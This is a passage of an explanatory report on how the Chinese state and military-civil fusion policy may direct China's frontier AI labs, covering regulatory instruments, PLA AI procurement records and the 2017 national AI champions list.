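# Military-civil fusion and state direction of China's frontier AI labs after DeepSeek

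## How the Chinese state can direct a private AI company

Private companies build China's most capable AI models, but the Chinese Communist Party and the government it runs have many ways to influence whom these companies hire, whose money they take and what they release. Foreign interest in this influence grew sharply after January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small Hangzhou lab funded by a hedge fund, published R1, a model that came close to the best American systems. Since then, reporters have described travel limits on AI staff, screening of investors, state money in a lab's funding round and draft export controls on models. China's military, the People's Liberation Army, has also adopted DeepSeek's models. Analysts disagree about whether DeepSeek's success prompted the state's closer attention, and about how far state influence extends into military work.

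### The labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models close to the best in the world. China has several, and they are not much alike.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with High-Flyer, a fund that trades by algorithm. The lab developed inside the fund, which financed it from trading revenues. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) reports that High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan in 2019 and 2021 on roughly 10,000 advanced chips, before American export controls made them hard to get. DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, so anyone can download a trained model's numerical parameters and run it. The company first took outside money in mid-2026, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*.

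Unlike the other labs, Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud-computing company for which AI is one business among several. Its Qwen team makes open-weight models with customers well beyond China. Airbnb's chief executive has said that his company uses Qwen for customer service (Fortune, 2026). In February 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a much improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described the three-trillion-parameter model as almost certain to become the top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights, which it did in November.

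Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had a market value of $95 billion in June 2026, well above DeepSeek's. It has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so exporting US technology to it requires a licence.

MiniMax, which trades in Hong Kong, was worth under $18 billion in June. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes the company's M4 model, which has 2.7 trillion parameters. MiniMax reserved some of its capabilities for a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

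StepFun has the lowest profile of the six. It reportedly raised $717 million in January 2026. *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) includes this round among those that government entities and state-backed corporations financed.

Chinese models trail the leading American ones by some months on broad measures, though Kimi K3 beat them in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, and Axios covered its release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released in June, on three new tests of hacking ability. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on such tasks, down from six to ten through most of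 2025, and it thinks the gap has roughly held. On the Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Several Chinese labs now sit alongside DeepSeek near the front of the Chinese field.

### The means of direction

State direction means that officials make or must approve decisions about a company's people, owners, technology or products. Chinese officials can do this in different ways, some much more observable than others.

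The oldest channel runs through the party committee. The party's rules call for a party unit in any organisation with a handful of party members, and by the end of 2017 the party counted units in 1.88 million non-state firms, about 73 percent of them. A unit may be a formality, but it can have real power if the company's charter requires the board or managers to consult it before they decide. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt searched the filings of 3,446 listed companies from 2015 to 2018 for charter amendments that added provisions on the party. *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private?* (Kennedy and Mazzocco, 2023) summarises their finding that about 6 percent of private companies had made such amendments, apparently without any rule requiring it, and that most of the amendments were symbolic. The data are old and exclude unlisted companies such as DeepSeek.

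A golden share is a small state holding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2016 the party newspaper People's Daily bought 1 percent of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto content. In 2021 a fund that the internet regulator and the finance ministry manage together took 1 percent stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the social network Weibo, and got a board seat at each. These stakes are too small to matter financially, and their purpose is to secure the board seats.

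State investment funds invest larger sums, and their rights are usually more ordinary. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures that Lazarus cites. A fund that buys shares may gain votes, and its investment also attracts private investors, who take it as a sign that the company is politically safe. The state's AI fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights in DeepSeek's funding round, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

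Officials can also steer a company as its customer or its supplier. State orders helped the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision become a large firm, a precedent that the pseudonymous Code Smith raises in *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek’s New Burdens*, written just after R1's release. For AI labs, computing power is scarcer than orders. Cities hand out vouchers that pay for processor time. Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan of them to more than 40 firms in March 2025, and Shanghai followed with a 6 billion yuan programme that covers up to the whole rental cost. The eligible fields match the central leadership's priorities, as Nye and Sun point out, and a start-up that chooses to work in another field pays full price.

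The state's most formal instrument is its approval of public models. Since 2023, a company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a licensing requirement. The CAC's auditors pay special attention to how a model answers politically sensitive questions. The CAC has approved more services over time. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, count 64 registered services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. A separate registration covers open release and licensing abroad, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it by October 2026, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global*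 (2026).

Exit restrictions are rules or practices that require people to get permission before leaving China. They apply to a company's employees rather than the company itself. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly given up their passports.

The state also uses "guidance", which may be its most important instrument and is certainly the hardest to study. An official phones the company or calls a meeting, and the company understands what it should do. In late April 2026 China's top planning body quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless the government cleared it, Lazarus writes. That summer officials met privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Because such guidance is not published,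 companies have no text to contest, and nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. Kennedy and Mazzocco read the National Intelligence Law of 2017 as also requiring every firm to hand over whatever information the authorities consider necessary for national security.

Nye and Sun argue that officials increasingly need none of this, because companies act first. They call such behaviour "proactive alignment" and cite DeepSeek, which released its models under a very permissive licence more than a year before a government work report promised support for open-source AI communities. The release is consistent with Liang anticipating what officials wanted, but he may simply have wanted developers to use his models. If no official made or had to approve the decision, it falls outside state direction as defined above, even if Beijing welcomed it.

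### Why state direction need not be military

Military direction means that the armed forces decide what work a company does. A contract under which the PLA specified a system and a lab built it would be military direction. An officer who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on an army server, possibly without DeepSeek's knowledge, is using the company's product, not directing its work.

The Chinese state can easily direct a company without giving it military work, because civilian bodies hold most of the instruments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers models, the state planners and the finance ministry deal with capital, and cities hand out computing vouchers. These bodies are usually concerned with what chatbots say about politics, who owns shares, and whether know-how leaves the country, none of which gives a lab a military task. A lab could need permission for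 its investors and its engineers' holiday travel and still do no work for the PLA.

The separation between the government and the army does not rule out military direction of a lab, because the party commands both. Its policy of military-civil fusion aims to move technology, talent and capital between the civilian economy and the armed forces. An official with leverage over a lab could use it on the PLA's behalf, but showing that this has happened requires evidence beyond a golden share or a confiscated passport.

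### Party-state capitalism and its critics

The best-known general account of these arrangements is *Party-state capitalism in China*, by the political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai. Economists had long called China "state capitalist", meaning roughly that the state owns big firms and intervenes in markets to promote growth. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that the label no longer fits, because the party now puts its political survival before development. A ProMarket summary of their argument highlights widespread state shareholding, a blurred boundary between state and private firms, and growing demands that companies, including foreign ones, respect the party's political positions. On this view, who owns DeepSeek matters less than it would elsewhere, because the party can get its way in a company it does not own.

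The main objection to this theory is that its evidence concerns instruments the state may not use. Kennedy and Mazzocco support this objection with Lin and Milhaupt's own data. Few private firms had written the party into their charters, those that did mostly adopted symbolic provisions, and nobody has shown how golden shares affect a company's decisions. Kennedy and Mazzocco write that a golden share might amount to nationalisation, matter for a few decisions, or mean almost nothing. They conclude that foreign governments should judge Chinese companies case by case. Other scholars object that companies also influence the state. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* reports Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu's finding that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help to shape AI safeguards.

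Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes something in between, which she calls managed pluralism. The state provides power, data centres and a protected market for domestic chips, and companies compete with one another. This describes the Chinese field in 2026 well, with half a dozen labs undercutting one another on price, but it leaves open what happens when one of these companies becomes famous.

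### Three explanations of tighter control

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into periods that follow the leadership's confidence, and argue that the state tightens control when Chinese companies succeed. By 2020 Chinese firms dominated the world market for face recognition, and officials felt able to discipline the technology companies. They stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Regulators relented after ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as economic growth dropped to about 3 percent. A draft rule of April 2023 had demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have achieved. The final version was much milder, after scholars objected and companies, Baidu above all, lobbied quietly. Confidence returned with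 R1, and Singer and Sheehan write that "renewed strength breeds renewed control impulses". They add that Beijing still had reason to go gently in 2025, because the economy was weak and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year.

This theory is about the mood of the leadership, so it doesn't by itself explain why the state would control DeepSeek in particular. The research group ORCA adds that the party wants to avoid a second Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder whose fame outgrew the party's influence over him. With that addition, the theory predicts that controls arrive soon after a breakthrough and fall first and hardest on the lab that made it. Labs that lag behind should face lighter controls, and controls should loosen if Chinese models fall well behind again.

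Another explanation gives Washington as large a role as Beijing. In *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* (2022), Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai describe a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look threatening to the other and provoke more of the same. The party tightens its control over firms, and foreign governments conclude that Chinese firms are arms of the state and restrict them. Beijing then sees more reason to guard its technology and capital. Their essay *The New China Shock* (2022) already described both governments screening investment in each direction. Both works predate DeepSeek, so applying their argument to AI labs extends it, but the extension is easy to make. In January 2025 the United States began barring its investors from backing Chinese AI companies, and about fifteen months later China began requiring clearance for American investment.

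If rivalry with the United States drives the controls, we should expect them to cover whole strategic fields at once, regardless of how well the firms in them are doing. StepFun would face the same rules as Moonshot, and chipmakers that trail their American competitors would face comparable ones. The timing of the controls would follow American actions, or alarming American models, more closely than Chinese model releases.

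Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who described the licensing rule, expects something different, because the state needs what the labs make. She argues that a government that is the AI industry's regulator, investor, supplier and customer lacks a strong commitment to strict rules. Wanning Sun and Marina Zhang drew a similar lesson within days of R1's release. In *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* (2025), they wrote that it was sending Beijing the message that "excessive control kills innovation". In terms of bargaining power, this implies that the most capable labs get the best terms. A founder whose models the country cannot replace should be able to keep his votes, continue publishing weights and win changes to draft rules, while a weaker lab that needs state money takes it on the state's conditions. However, Angela Zhang has described Chinese technology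 regulation as a cycle in which a relaxed phase gives way to a sudden strict one and then to another relaxed one, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*.

Zhang and the rivalry theorists disagree most about American chip controls. Zhang argues that each new restriction makes the labs more valuable to Beijing and strict regulation less attractive. The rivalry theorists, who see a security dilemma, argue that such restrictions give Beijing another reason to hold on to its engineers, its models and its companies' shares.

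## Military-civil fusion as policy and in contract records

Americans who argue that Chinese AI labs must work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually point to military-civil fusion, a policy whose roots are decades older than the labs. Weinstein (2021), an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told a congressional commission that it was "a holistic approach to national development". It covers infrastructure, satellites and disaster relief as well as weapons. The policy is meant to move technology from civilian firms to the PLA ("spin-on"), which is the direction that matters for AI labs, and from the arms industry to civilian firms ("spin-off").

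### From Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods too, under a policy called civil-military integration. According to the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), Deng wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi Jinping wants to join the two so that each strengthens the other.

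*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how hard it was to get private firms into defence work. In the 1990s and 2000s, few of them could raise the money or build the skills for it. The PLA kept buying from the state-owned arms groups, and some senior officers seem to have preferred those groups out of habit or corruption, even where a private supplier may have had something better.

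Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the term "military-civil fusion" at the 2007 party congress, and Xi made it a national strategy in March 2015. In 2016 the party's Central Committee, the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, issued a joint opinion on developing the economy and defence together. The Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion first met in 2017, with Xi as its director, and that October the party wrote the strategy into its constitution. A longer strategy outline followed in 2018, but the leadership had not published it in full when Kania (2023) gave her testimony to the US Congress's China commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*. Provinces and some cities set up similar commissions, and the industry ministry and several military departments opened fusion offices. Kania finds it hard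 to tell how well these bodies coordinate.

Kania and Laskai see this activity as a sign of weakness. They argue that Xi put himself in charge of fusion because, after decades of attempts, the PLA was still cut off from most of the commercial technology sector.

### The machinery

A private company that wants to develop or make advanced weapons needs a licence, the Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate. About 1,000 private companies held one in 2016, and about 2,300 held a similar permit for equipment makers in 2018. These numbers are small for an economy of China's size, though they exclude suppliers whose products need neither document. Kania quotes a Beijing law firm that blamed the low numbers on long application times, overlapping regulators and the cost of keeping a licence. The authorities later cut the number of certificates from four to three.

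Foreign investment is another obstacle, and may be the most important one for AI labs. When Kania and Laskai wrote, companies with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the licences needed to participate fully, although officials might make exceptions for companies they valued highly. The security firm Qihoo 360 gave up its New York listing and listed in China instead, apparently to prove its loyalty. If the rule still stands, MiniMax's Hong Kong listing probably counts against it, while DeepSeek, which took no outside money until 2026, had no such problem. In that case, China's recent requirement that labs get clearance before accepting American capital could also keep more of them eligible for defence work, whether or not that is its purpose.

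Shared laboratories give the PLA access to researchers without buying anything. In 2016 the PLA's Naval Engineering University joined two cable makers and a Beijing university in founding one for undersea optical networks. The search company Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state's main military electronics group, and the two reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Tianjin's city government set up an AI fusion centre that partners with the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

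Technical standards are probably no less important, since a supplier that must meet one standard for civilian customers and another for the army may have to design the same part twice. A 2018 plan aimed to remove overlaps and conflicts between military and civilian standards, and an official opinion had to take up the same task in 2019.

Investment funds have attracted more attention. Kania and Laskai count more than 35 fusion funds founded since 2015, with a combined target of 447 billion yuan ($68.5 billion). They warn against taking the total at face value because some funds seem not to have spent what they raised, some may have claimed more than they raised, and some may pass money back to the state arms groups. The finance ministry has its own national fusion fund, separate from the state AI fund that bought into DeepSeek.

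People also move between the military and civilian sides. In 2018 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Military Science agreed to run joint projects and train staff together. A new military research institute with its own AI centre has recruited a growing number of civilians. Planners of the militia, China's part-time reserve, want to recruit AI technicians and e-sports players.

The PLA has also tried to make itself easier for companies to find. It opened a procurement website in 2015, and in 2017 it set up a unit in Shenzhen to buy commercial technology quickly. Kania thinks the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit inspired the Shenzhen unit. PLA bodies also run contests, including one for AI that recognises objects in images and one for algorithms that fight simulated joint operations. Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek helped organise a military contest in machine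 reading, which has obvious uses in intelligence work.

Almost all of these measures make military work easier to get and more profitable without obliging any company to seek it.

### What happened to the term

Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in recent years, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear and that Beijing's aims for the defence industry have not changed. A plausible guess is that the phrase became a liability once Washington began citing it when denying visas and restricting companies.

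The 14th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2021, already used plainer wording, promising to deepen "military-civil S&T collaboration and innovation" in several fields, including AI. The nearest successor term is Xi's phrase usually translated as "integrated national strategic systems and strategic capabilities". In a note to its translation of the party's October 2025 proposals for the next plan, CSET explains the phrase as broad organisational, economic, logistical and human support for the military, including better access to resources and a more advanced arms industry. Military commentators have also adopted it, for example in Zhong's *Deepening Cross-Military Reform*. Xi used a version of it in his report to the October 2017 party congress, when fusion was at the height of its prominence, so he did not coin it to replace the older term.

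The government released the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 13 March 2026. Chapter 56 has the newer phrase as its title, and Euclera's English translation of the chapter does not contain the words "military-civil fusion". The chapter still keeps most of the old programme, including joint planning, shared resources, common standards and the reporting of military needs to civilian authorities. It also contains a promise to "improve the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian side. It does not mention AI or any company.

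Tang writes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that that channel is new to the five-year plans of the Xi era. The Chinese text uses "green channels", a common expression for a fast lane through a bureaucracy. Tang, who still calls this the section on military-civil fusion, takes the promise of a fast lane as evidence that the ordinary route remains blocked. The army's newspaper complained in 2019 that private participation was slow or even stalled in some regions, and officials were still simplifying the certificates in 2025. Tang notes that new regulations and purges of senior officers have left less room for superficial compliance, so the next five years may go better than the last ten.

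China's leadership wanted civilian AI for the military years before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and wrote that goal into a national plan in 2021. Fusion policy can therefore explain why the PLA would be interested in a good Chinese model, but it can't by itself explain why officials began to treat the labs differently after R1's release.

### The dispute over compulsion

The strongest claims about fusion come from the first Trump administration. Vice President Mike Pence said that Chinese companies "must share their technologies with the Chinese military" under both law and presidential order. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim in January 2020. The investor Peter Thiel believed that a recent amendment to China's constitution imposed this duty. According to Foreign Affairs' *Can China's Military Win the Tech War?*, US officials have called fusion a "malign agenda"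 and a "global security threat". If Pence and Pompeo were right, DeepSeek has had to share its technology with the PLA since Liang Wenfeng founded it, regardless of its later success.

Kania and Laskai reply that no such law exists. Thiel had confused the party's constitution with the state's. In 2017 the party added fusion to a list of strategies in its constitution, which binds only party members. The list also includes reviving the countryside. The national legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but the project had apparently stalled by the time Kania testified in 2023. Chinese specialists complain that the lack of a law holds fusion back, which suggests that companies are not already required to take part.

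China's general security laws are harder to dismiss. The National Security Law of 2015 requires every company to safeguard national security, and the National Defence Law of 1997 provided for action against anyone who refused defence obligations. Kania and Laskai think such clauses are vague enough to cover a demand for technology but unlikely to work as a regular way of getting it. Kennedy and Mazzocco read the 2017 intelligence law more strictly.

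Kania and Laskai also concede that if officials badly want something a company has, they can get it without a law. In a companion article, Defense One's *A Sharper Approach to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021), they accept that Chinese companies have on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But they argue that force does not produce cooperation on the scale that modern weapons require. A weapons system may have tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and nobody can run such a network by confiscation. Companies can also stall. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi handed it over as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused the central bank's request for data for its credit-scoring scheme. These episodes predate the height of the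 crackdown on technology companies, and executives may be less bold now.

The argument from complexity applies less well to AI models than to aircraft. A trained model is a set of files, and an official who could compel a lab to hand them over would have a working product the same day. If a lab publishes its weights, the PLA can use them without asking. Officials could not so easily seize the next model, which depends on researchers who want to build it and might leave if the army effectively became their employer. Coercion therefore looks more useful for obtaining one model than for running a lab, and open release has removed much of the reason to use it.

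Kania and Laskai's most quoted number is a 2019 estimate by Chinese experts that 2 percent of China's private high-tech companies did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010.

In Foreign Policy's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, Weinstein pointed to a report that the genomics company BGI was working with the Chinese military, and to a former CIA official's remark that Tencent helps the security services whenever they need it. She argued that if an incomplete strategy yields such results, a successful one could be catastrophic. Her examples don't contradict the 2 percent figure, because she is concerned with what a company would do on request, while Kania and Laskai count what companies already do. The remark about Tencent is weak evidence about work for the PLA, since it comes from an unnamed official and concerns intelligence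 agencies.

By 2023 Kania sounded more worried. She told Congress that fusion would probably exceed comparable American programmes in scale, and that a few capable contributors could matter more than the number of firms involved. She still expected only a limited share of technology companies to work with the PLA in the near term. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025), an article by a US officer, goes further and credits the strategy with having sped up the PLA's modernisation.

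### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Contract records offer a better test than either side's anecdotes because they show who works for the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The buyer was usually the PLA and sometimes a state arms company. The notices name the product and the winner, about three-quarters give the price, and most list up to three bidders.

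The researchers first searched procurement documents for AI-related keywords. They then sorted the results by applying a longer set of keywords to project titles and, separately, by using an OpenAI language model to check each notice against their definition. Where the two methods disagreed, a person decided. Their broad definition includes language models, drones, virtual-reality trainers, specialised chips and data processing, and excludes only medical systems. Many of these contracts are unrelated to the kind of model that a frontier lab trains.

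Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won at least two, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, and sorts them into three classes. State-owned enterprises are companies that report state ownership, usually on their websites. Research institutions are universities and laboratories that are not part of state-owned enterprises. All other companies are "nontraditional vendors", a term the researchers borrowed from a Pentagon advisory board.

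| Class | Repeat winners | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The number of state enterprises is what remains of the 338, and their contract count is an estimate from the totals and averages.)

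Private vendors won the most contracts, but state enterprises received more money. Among repeat winners, state enterprises took about 63 percent of the disclosed value and nontraditional vendors about 26 percent. Eleven of the fifteen most successful organisations were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. CETC won 90 contracts, the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, won 114 between them. Some civilian universities also won contracts with clear military uses, such as Tsinghua University's contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

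The 2,090 notices with a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. Either public notices cover only a small part of the PLA's spending on AI, or the PLA was still buying little AI, or both.

Companies are classed as nontraditional vendors when they report no state ownership, but McFaul and colleagues say that many of them almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, which has been on the US Entity List since 2019. In 2021 iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. Sichuan Tengden is even harder to treat as independent of the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft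 design institute founded it in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has since flown missions around Japan and Taiwan, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. This is the kind of result fusion's planners hoped for, but Tengden's origins and funding make it a poor example of the PLA drawing on a private sector that grew up independently.

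Even so, 243 repeat vendors in one field of technology is more than Kania and Laskai's account would suggest. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was raising fusion to a national strategy. Chinese technology was booming in those years anyway, and the researchers decline to credit the policy. They have no comparable figures from before 2023. The number of notices for May to December rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024 (the study misprints the increase as 16 percent), and their value rose 12.5 percent.

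They also found that each class won a little over 60 percent of the contracts it bid for, which they take as a sign that state enterprises face real competition. This is weak evidence, because the notices list only the top three bidders and omit the other losers. The study concludes only that Beijing's efforts "may be yielding results". A month later, two of its three researchers made a stronger claim in a Foreign Policy article, *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military*, which describes a rapid integration of civilian innovation into the armed forces (Bresnick and McFaul, 2025).

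The records support Kania and Laskai's view on compulsion. Thousands of organisations competed for contracts worth a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and they had commercial reasons to do so. Military work can pay better than civilian work, registered suppliers get subsidies, and a firm that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for non-public ones. But the records suggest that Kania and Laskai's 2021 account of the barriers to private firms was too bleak or is now out of date.

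### Frontier labs and the limits of public notices

McFaul and colleagues name no frontier lab as a contract winner, and the companies they discuss do not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax or StepFun. Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has become a centre of Chinese AI, but only five of the repeat winners have their headquarters there.

One of the six labs could still have won a contract. The study names only a small part of the 338 repeat winners, and it doesn't classify the 1,222 organisations that won once, which together account for more than two-fifths of the contracts. A lab with a single small award could easily be among them. The study does make it unlikely that any of the six was a leading public supplier in those two years.

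A more important limitation is that the contract data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they cannot show whether success at the frontier brought a lab closer to the PLA. As a baseline, they show that before R1 the PLA's known AI suppliers were arms groups, research institutions and several hundred mostly small and young firms. If the armed forces have since begun to direct the labs, later contract notices might name a lab as a supplier in place of CETC or iFlytek Digital.

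Contract records might also show nothing, because much military work never appears in a public notice. Classified contracts are not published, and neither are many of the follow-on contracts that the PLA awards by invitation. A joint laboratory may involve no purchase, and notices need not name subcontractors. When a vendor builds a tool on a lab's open-weight model, the notice names only the vendor. The PLA's later purchases of DeepSeek-based tools therefore do not require a contract with DeepSeek.

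## National champions, from the 2017 list to DeepSeek

China's civilian ministries have been more open than the PLA about which AI companies they favour. A national champion is a company that the state favours, formally or informally, to lead a strategic industry. The first formal champions in AI date from November 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology picked four companies to build "open innovation platforms". Meng and Dai's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'* described the four as China's first batch of national champions in AI. DeepSeek became an informal champion seven years later, without any known designation.

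### The national team

Each company got one field, and officials opened up some public resource to help it in that field. *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), an article from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists the field and the resource for each of the first five members.

| Company | Field | What officials opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving vehicles | Space for road tests |
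| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech and language | The court system |
| SenseTime (added in 2018) | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

In August 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, for a total of fifteen. They included Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition companies Yitu and Megvii (Zhao, 2019, *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform*). Huawei took basic hardware and software, the retailer JD.com supply chains, Xiaomi smart homes and the insurer Ping An finance (Jin, 2019, *Huawei, Xiaomi and Other Chinese Firms to Give Public Access*). The industry ministry had a separate plan to choose up to three companies in each of 17 areas and give them "great support and promotion" (South China Morning Post, *China to boost its 'national team'*). Being chosen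 can't have meant very much when the plan allowed for as many as 51 companies.

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set out the terms for running a platform in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019). Companies could apply on their own or with a recommendation from their province. Each applicant had to choose one specific field, and in principle each field got only one platform. The applicant also had to be a technical leader already and to commit its own money and staff, since the ministry expected companies to pay for most of the work. In return for the title, a company had to share test datasets, models and software with smaller companies and send the ministry an annual report through its province.

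Some of the experts who reviewed applications came from the existing platforms, so Baidu or Tencent could have had a say in who joined them. The ministry could also close a platform. The introduction to CSET's English translation says it could do so at any time and for any reason, but the text itself gives two grounds: the operator can no longer carry out its duties, or the platform has "a negative effect on society", which could cover a great deal.

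DigiChina plays down the privilege of being a national champion and sees the scheme mainly as a way to get small companies using shared tools. It thinks the big companies would probably have built such platforms anyway. But the access that came with the title was valuable. iFlytek worked with Shanghai's courts on a case-handling system, and Tencent's software screened patients at a Shenzhen hospital for diabetic eye disease. The chosen companies also got to shape technical standards that their competitors would have to follow. However, DigiChina warned that the political label could hurt them in rich foreign markets.

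The scheme was a mild form of state direction. Officials had to approve the platform and could shut it down, but companies volunteered, and the guidance did not regulate their investors or their employees' travel.

### The list and the leaders of 2026

Of the six frontier labs leading the Chinese field in 2026, only Alibaba was among the fifteen, and the ministry had chosen it for smart cities. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023. Zhipu was founded in 2019, the year of the list's big expansion, but was not added then. The list stayed open to applicants, so any of the three could have joined later, though there is no known announcement that one did.

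The terms help to explain the mismatch. A company had to lead its field before it applied, which ruled out most start-ups. It also had to name a single application area, which does not suit a model that writes code, answers medical questions and translates. The ministry was choosing leaders in the AI of 2017, which consisted largely of separate systems for faces, voices and roads. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds that Chinese models caught up with, or even overtook, their foreign counterparts only after years of lagging behind.

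Baidu and Tencent, two of the four original members of the national team, still make language models. DeepSeek was never known to be on the team, but according to *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025), both companies were offering R1 to customers alongside their own models within weeks of its release.

Beijing also still uses formal platforms. In July 2025 officials launched AI Huanxin, a national open-source platform that brings together state-owned companies, private champions and others. The state telecom operator China Mobile leads it, under the guidance of the agency that supervises central state companies, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025). In 2017, by contrast, the ministry put private companies in charge of all the platforms.

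### Police contracts and face recognition

The best evidence on whether state favour makes AI companies more productive concerns government contracts rather than national champion status. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. This software needs enormous numbers of images for training, and China's police have far more of them than any company could collect. A company that wins a police contract gets access to footage and can reuse it, or an algorithm trained on it, in commercial products such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

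The three economists identified 7,837 companies in the field and matched them with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. For 919 of the companies, the first government contract came from a public security body. To measure output, they counted the software products each company registered with the industry ministry. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into commercial, government and general software.

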